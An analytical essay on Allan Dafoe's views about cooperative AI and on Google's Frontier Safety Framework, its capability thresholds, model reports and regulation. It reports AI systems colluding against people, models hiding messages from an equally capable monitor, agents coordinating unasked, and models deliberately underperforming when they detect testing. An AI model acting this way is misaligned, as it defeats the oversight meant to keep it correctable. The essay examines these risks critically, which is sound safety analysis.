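Some of this may be too pessimistic. Hammond and colleagues note that many AI agents will be built on the same underlying model, which may make it easier for them to predict one another. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other will probably make the same choice. Dafoe's argument about alien minds therefore applies best to systems that rival countries have built separately and in secret, which are also the systems he has most reason to worry about.

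Hammond and colleagues distinguish between agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate and agents whose goals conflict. They expect more capable AI to do better in the first case. In the second, greater ability may make the results worse, because each agent also gets better at pursuing its own side's advantage. Negotiators bluff and withhold information because it benefits them, and greater intelligence does not remove that incentive. The report comes from the foundation that Dafoe helped to set up, so it is not independent of him, but its reasoning is sound. Christiano and Shulman's forecast looks likely to hold for teams of agents with a common aim, but is much less certain for the agents of rival powers.

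### When AIs cooperate against people

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cooperation within a group can hurt people outside it. Criminals can cooperate, and so can students who share answers in an exam. AIs that dealt with each other far faster than with humans might leave people out of their trade.

A simple version of this may already have happened at German petrol stations, which began widely adopting software in 2017 that set prices partly by monitoring competitors. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The researchers who studied the change concluded that the programs had probably learned to keep prices high together.

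The danger is greater when AIs are supposed to check each other, because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to watch another and fail if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched, and more powerful models did it better. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI, reported that many OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another without being asked. This finding supports the view that AIs will learn to work together without special help, and it makes the caution that Dafoe attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares look wiser than it did when he gave the interview.

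Dafoe called collusion probably one of the biggest downsides of his programme for AGI safety and wanted researchers to put it at the top of their agenda, but he still thinks the gains are larger. He compares cooperative skill to trade, which can make some people lose customers but eventually benefits virtually everyone. The comparison is less reassuring for AI oversight, because people who lose control of a powerful system may not get a second chance, whereas a merchant who loses a customer can look for another.

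In the 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that skills such as understanding an opponent and making credible commitments also help with threats, but they expect these gains to cancel out if everyone improves, as they do when two chess players both train. They add that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because the leaders who have them became more careful. But a balance of threats can hold for decades and still be terribly risky, and Dafoe himself said in the interview that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably done humanity more expected harm than the world wars.

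A more promising answer in the same paper is to favour kinds of cooperation that are hard to turn into coercion. A contract needs every party's consent, so it is safer than a commitment that one party can make alone. Country A's promise in the arms example was the riskier kind, because a promise to keep the limit only if B does is also a threat to build weapons if B does not.

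## What does Google's Frontier Safety Framework require, and who checks?

Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests its most capable models for a short list of severe dangers. If a model reaches a danger threshold, Google does not release it until someone inside the company accepts the remaining risk. Google does most of the checking itself. Outside testers see part of the work, and since 2026 California and EU regulators have had some power to punish failures.

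Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that such commitments are not "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody. He sees the framework as a proto-regulation, an early form of rules that could later become law. His work on commitment problems suggests that a promise is credible if breaking it would hurt the company, which is unlikely unless outsiders can tell that it was broken.

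### How the current version works

Google published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, added recommendations on how tightly to guard dangerous models against theft (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0, published that September, defined the framework's danger thresholds more precisely and described Google DeepMind's risk assessments in more detail (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest listed on Google DeepMind's safety page.

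The thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what the model would need to be able to do at a minimum. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five, each with a recommended level of security for the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it:

| Area | A model reaches the CCL when it... | Security level |
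|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
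| Acceleration of AI research | has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Level 2+ is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and the higher levels are stricter.

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant but less than severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

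Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning evaluations to see how close it is to each Critical Capability Level (CCL). Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it, and a model that crosses the threshold might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

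Google can also respond by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This makes sense when a test is too easy. But it is also the easiest way to stop an alert, so outsiders would need to know when Google does it and why.

If a model reaches a CCL, staff develop safeguards, try to break them, and estimate the risk that remains. They also write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model once what it calls the "appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

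The framework refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for the safeguards. They propose guarding against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, watching for abuse, limiting who can use risky abilities, and protecting the model's weights. They also want developers to address misalignment by training the model to behave well, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training failed.

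### What a test can miss

A dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to measure the most a model can do. Testers give it extra computing time and software tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. In a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind researchers tried the method on the first Gemini models and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities.

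A good result on such a test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a bad result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out, which users may then discover months after release. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose.

Dafoe suggests staged release to deal with abilities that testing misses. A company gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and then gives more people access. Real users try things that testers didn't think of, and the company can still withdraw the model or add safeguards.

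Staged release works well for abilities that many users will come across, but it is much weaker against rare and dangerous users. If one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Staged release also can't help with open-weight models, which a company can't take back, or with harm from a model that Google's staff are using before release.

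### One model's assessment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, shows what the process now involves. It came out in October 2026, the same month that Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in a post on its blog, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Google assessed Argon against CCLs for weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control (its heading for misalignment and automated AI research), and against TCLs for weapons and loss of control. The CCL assessment for manipulation is about 11 pages long, compared with five for weapons and two for cyber attacks. That may be because Google still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and has to explain more of its method.

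In the weapons assessment, Google also considered whether Argon could detect that it was being tested and might deliberately underperform. Independent testers helped assess all three kinds of misuse.

Google then checked how much dangerous use its safeguards covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It did this for cyber attacks and weapons, but the chapter on misuse safeguards has no such tests for manipulation. Google also describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind and systems for monitoring the model's own actions.

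Google's reporting shows the least outside testing on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The misuse chapters have sections on independent testing, but the assessment of this risk only describes the threat and reports two findings. Google found that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

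### Is AI already speeding up Google's research?

If Google's finding is right, Argon had not reached the CCL for accelerating AI research. A model reaches that threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, rather than a machine rewriting itself without human help. Others at the lab had used similar language. Shunyu Yao, a DeepMind researcher, called Gemini 3.8 Flash "one giant leap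 for RSI [recursive self-improvement]" (Fortune, 2026).

Both statements can be true. Suppose AI research gets harder each year, so that progress would have slowed by a third without help from AI. If AI exactly offsets that slowdown, it is a major factor in Google's progress, even though progress is no faster than before.

The thresholds could miss a laboratory that depends on AI for most of its research. It wouldn't reach the acceleration CCL if its progress were no faster, or the automation CCL if every team still needed some people. But it would already have lost much of the protection that comes from having humans do the work, and that loss is one of Dafoe's reasons for worrying about AGI.

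This CCL also applies only after a model has sped up research, whereas the others describe what a model could do. Google therefore depends on its alert threshold to give warning in time.

There is also a conflict of interest. An executive has reason to emphasize how much AI helps his researchers, but a finding of substantial acceleration would require the company to tighten security and write a safety case. Google says it may use information about its own progress to judge this threshold. That is sensible because nobody else has better data, but it leaves outsiders with little to check Google's answer against.

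Anthropic gave METR, an outside group, extensive access to the company to examine the same question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

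Readers of an assessment like this would get a second opinion and learn what Google had held back, though the assessment would not necessarily settle the matter at the company. Google promises outside evaluators much less in its framework. It says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but gives them no right to publish their findings or to disclose that Google removed something.

### How much does Google leave to its own judgement?

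Google doesn't name the body that approves a release. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". A reader can't tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for shipping the product, or whether Dafoe's team can object. This matters more now that Kavukcuoglu has taken over Gemini.

Google can also take its rivals' models into account, and may conclude that its own release adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. There is a good argument for this, since holding back a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

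If every company reasons this way, one careless release makes the next look harmless, and companies can use both to justify a third. Each company may be right that it adds only a small risk, but the public ends up with several poorly guarded models instead of one. The rule brings the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes into the safety process.

Google can also use a lower security level than the framework recommends if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. It can even publish a model's weights if it decides the benefits outweigh the risks.

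What Google must approve depends on how it plans to use the model:

- **Release outside Google:** someone must accept the remaining risk if the model has reached any CCL or TCL, although small releases to trusted testers can skip the full assessment.
- **High-risk use inside Google:** this includes automating AI research or building internal security systems. It needs approval if the model has reached one of the research or misalignment levels, but not if it has reached only a misuse level.
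- **Further training:** Google must judge that its security is adequate, but it doesn't need to show that the other safeguards work.

The exemption for misuse is based on Google's view that background checks and access restrictions are enough protection against misuse by its own staff. That is plausible for weapons, since few employees would want to build one. But the framework doesn't set a level of ability at which Google would have to stop training.

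Google also acknowledges that some of its safeguards will protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends very strong security but says that the whole field must adopt it.

This is true, because a thief will steal from whichever company has the weakest security, but it also gives Google a ready reason to do less if others do not follow. Some have followed, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, though it noted substantial differences between them.

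### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the podcast came out, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of commitments the company had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Dafoe says Google staff had taken the White House commitments very seriously.

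On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained to TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. A Google spokesperson later said the company had tested the model internally before release. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had been involved.

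A short model card came out in mid-April. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said that the company published one detailed technical report per model family, and that the Gemini 2.5 report would follow general availability. The report appeared in June.

There is no sign that Google skipped the safety tests, and it eventually reported that the model had reached no CCL. Calling the model "experimental" is still a poor excuse for delaying the report when anyone could use the model for free. A small trial with trusted testers might not need a public report, but this release exposed the public to whatever risk the model posed. For three months, people had to trust Google about the full results.

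The episode counts against Dafoe's claim but does not refute it. Breaking the promise brought Google bad publicity, but evidently not enough to make it publish on time. Google has since become more forthcoming. Google DeepMind published a separate report on how it had applied the framework to Gemini 3 Pro, and the Argon report is far more detailed than the 2025 model card. But version 3.1 of the framework sets no deadline for publishing test results. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

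### Who gave the companies permission?

Wiblin pressed Dafoe on the fact that companies judge their own safety. Calling the framework a proto-regulation partly answers this, because it treats self-assessment as a temporary stage. Companies work out which tests and thresholds are practical, and governments can then make them compulsory. This is a reasonable way to begin while officials lack the expertise to write the tests themselves. Whether it is more than an excuse depends on whether the law catches up and whether companies help or hinder that.

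He also objected that the public never consented to the risks. Using a chatbot might count as consent, but an engineered pandemic could kill people who have never used one. The usual reply is that people consent to dangerous technologies, such as cars and medicines, through elected governments. That works for medicines because a regulator has to approve them before anyone can sell them. Google writes that its safeguards should balance safety with innovation, and under its framework the company decides what level of risk to other people is "acceptable". Better tests would inform that decision but wouldn't give the public more say in it.

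Wiblin also complained that AI companies praise regulation in general but do not back binding laws. Google's record mostly supports this. It objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In 2025 Google urged the federal government to override state AI laws with a single national approach, but Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law. Hassabis's essay for the DeepMind Institute on testing frontier models does little to change this record, since it is not an official Google position.

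Europe is a partial exception. In July 2025 Google agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while warning that the rules could slow European AI. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but it gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

The law has also moved in the direction Dafoe hoped for. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a company that repeated the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay would now risk breaking the law. This strongly supports the idea of a proto-regulation, because what was once a voluntary promise is now a legal duty.

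The duty is still fairly light. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than two minutes of Alphabet's revenue in 2024. The law also lets each company set its own thresholds, so a vaguer framework is harder to violate.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is more than $10 billion.
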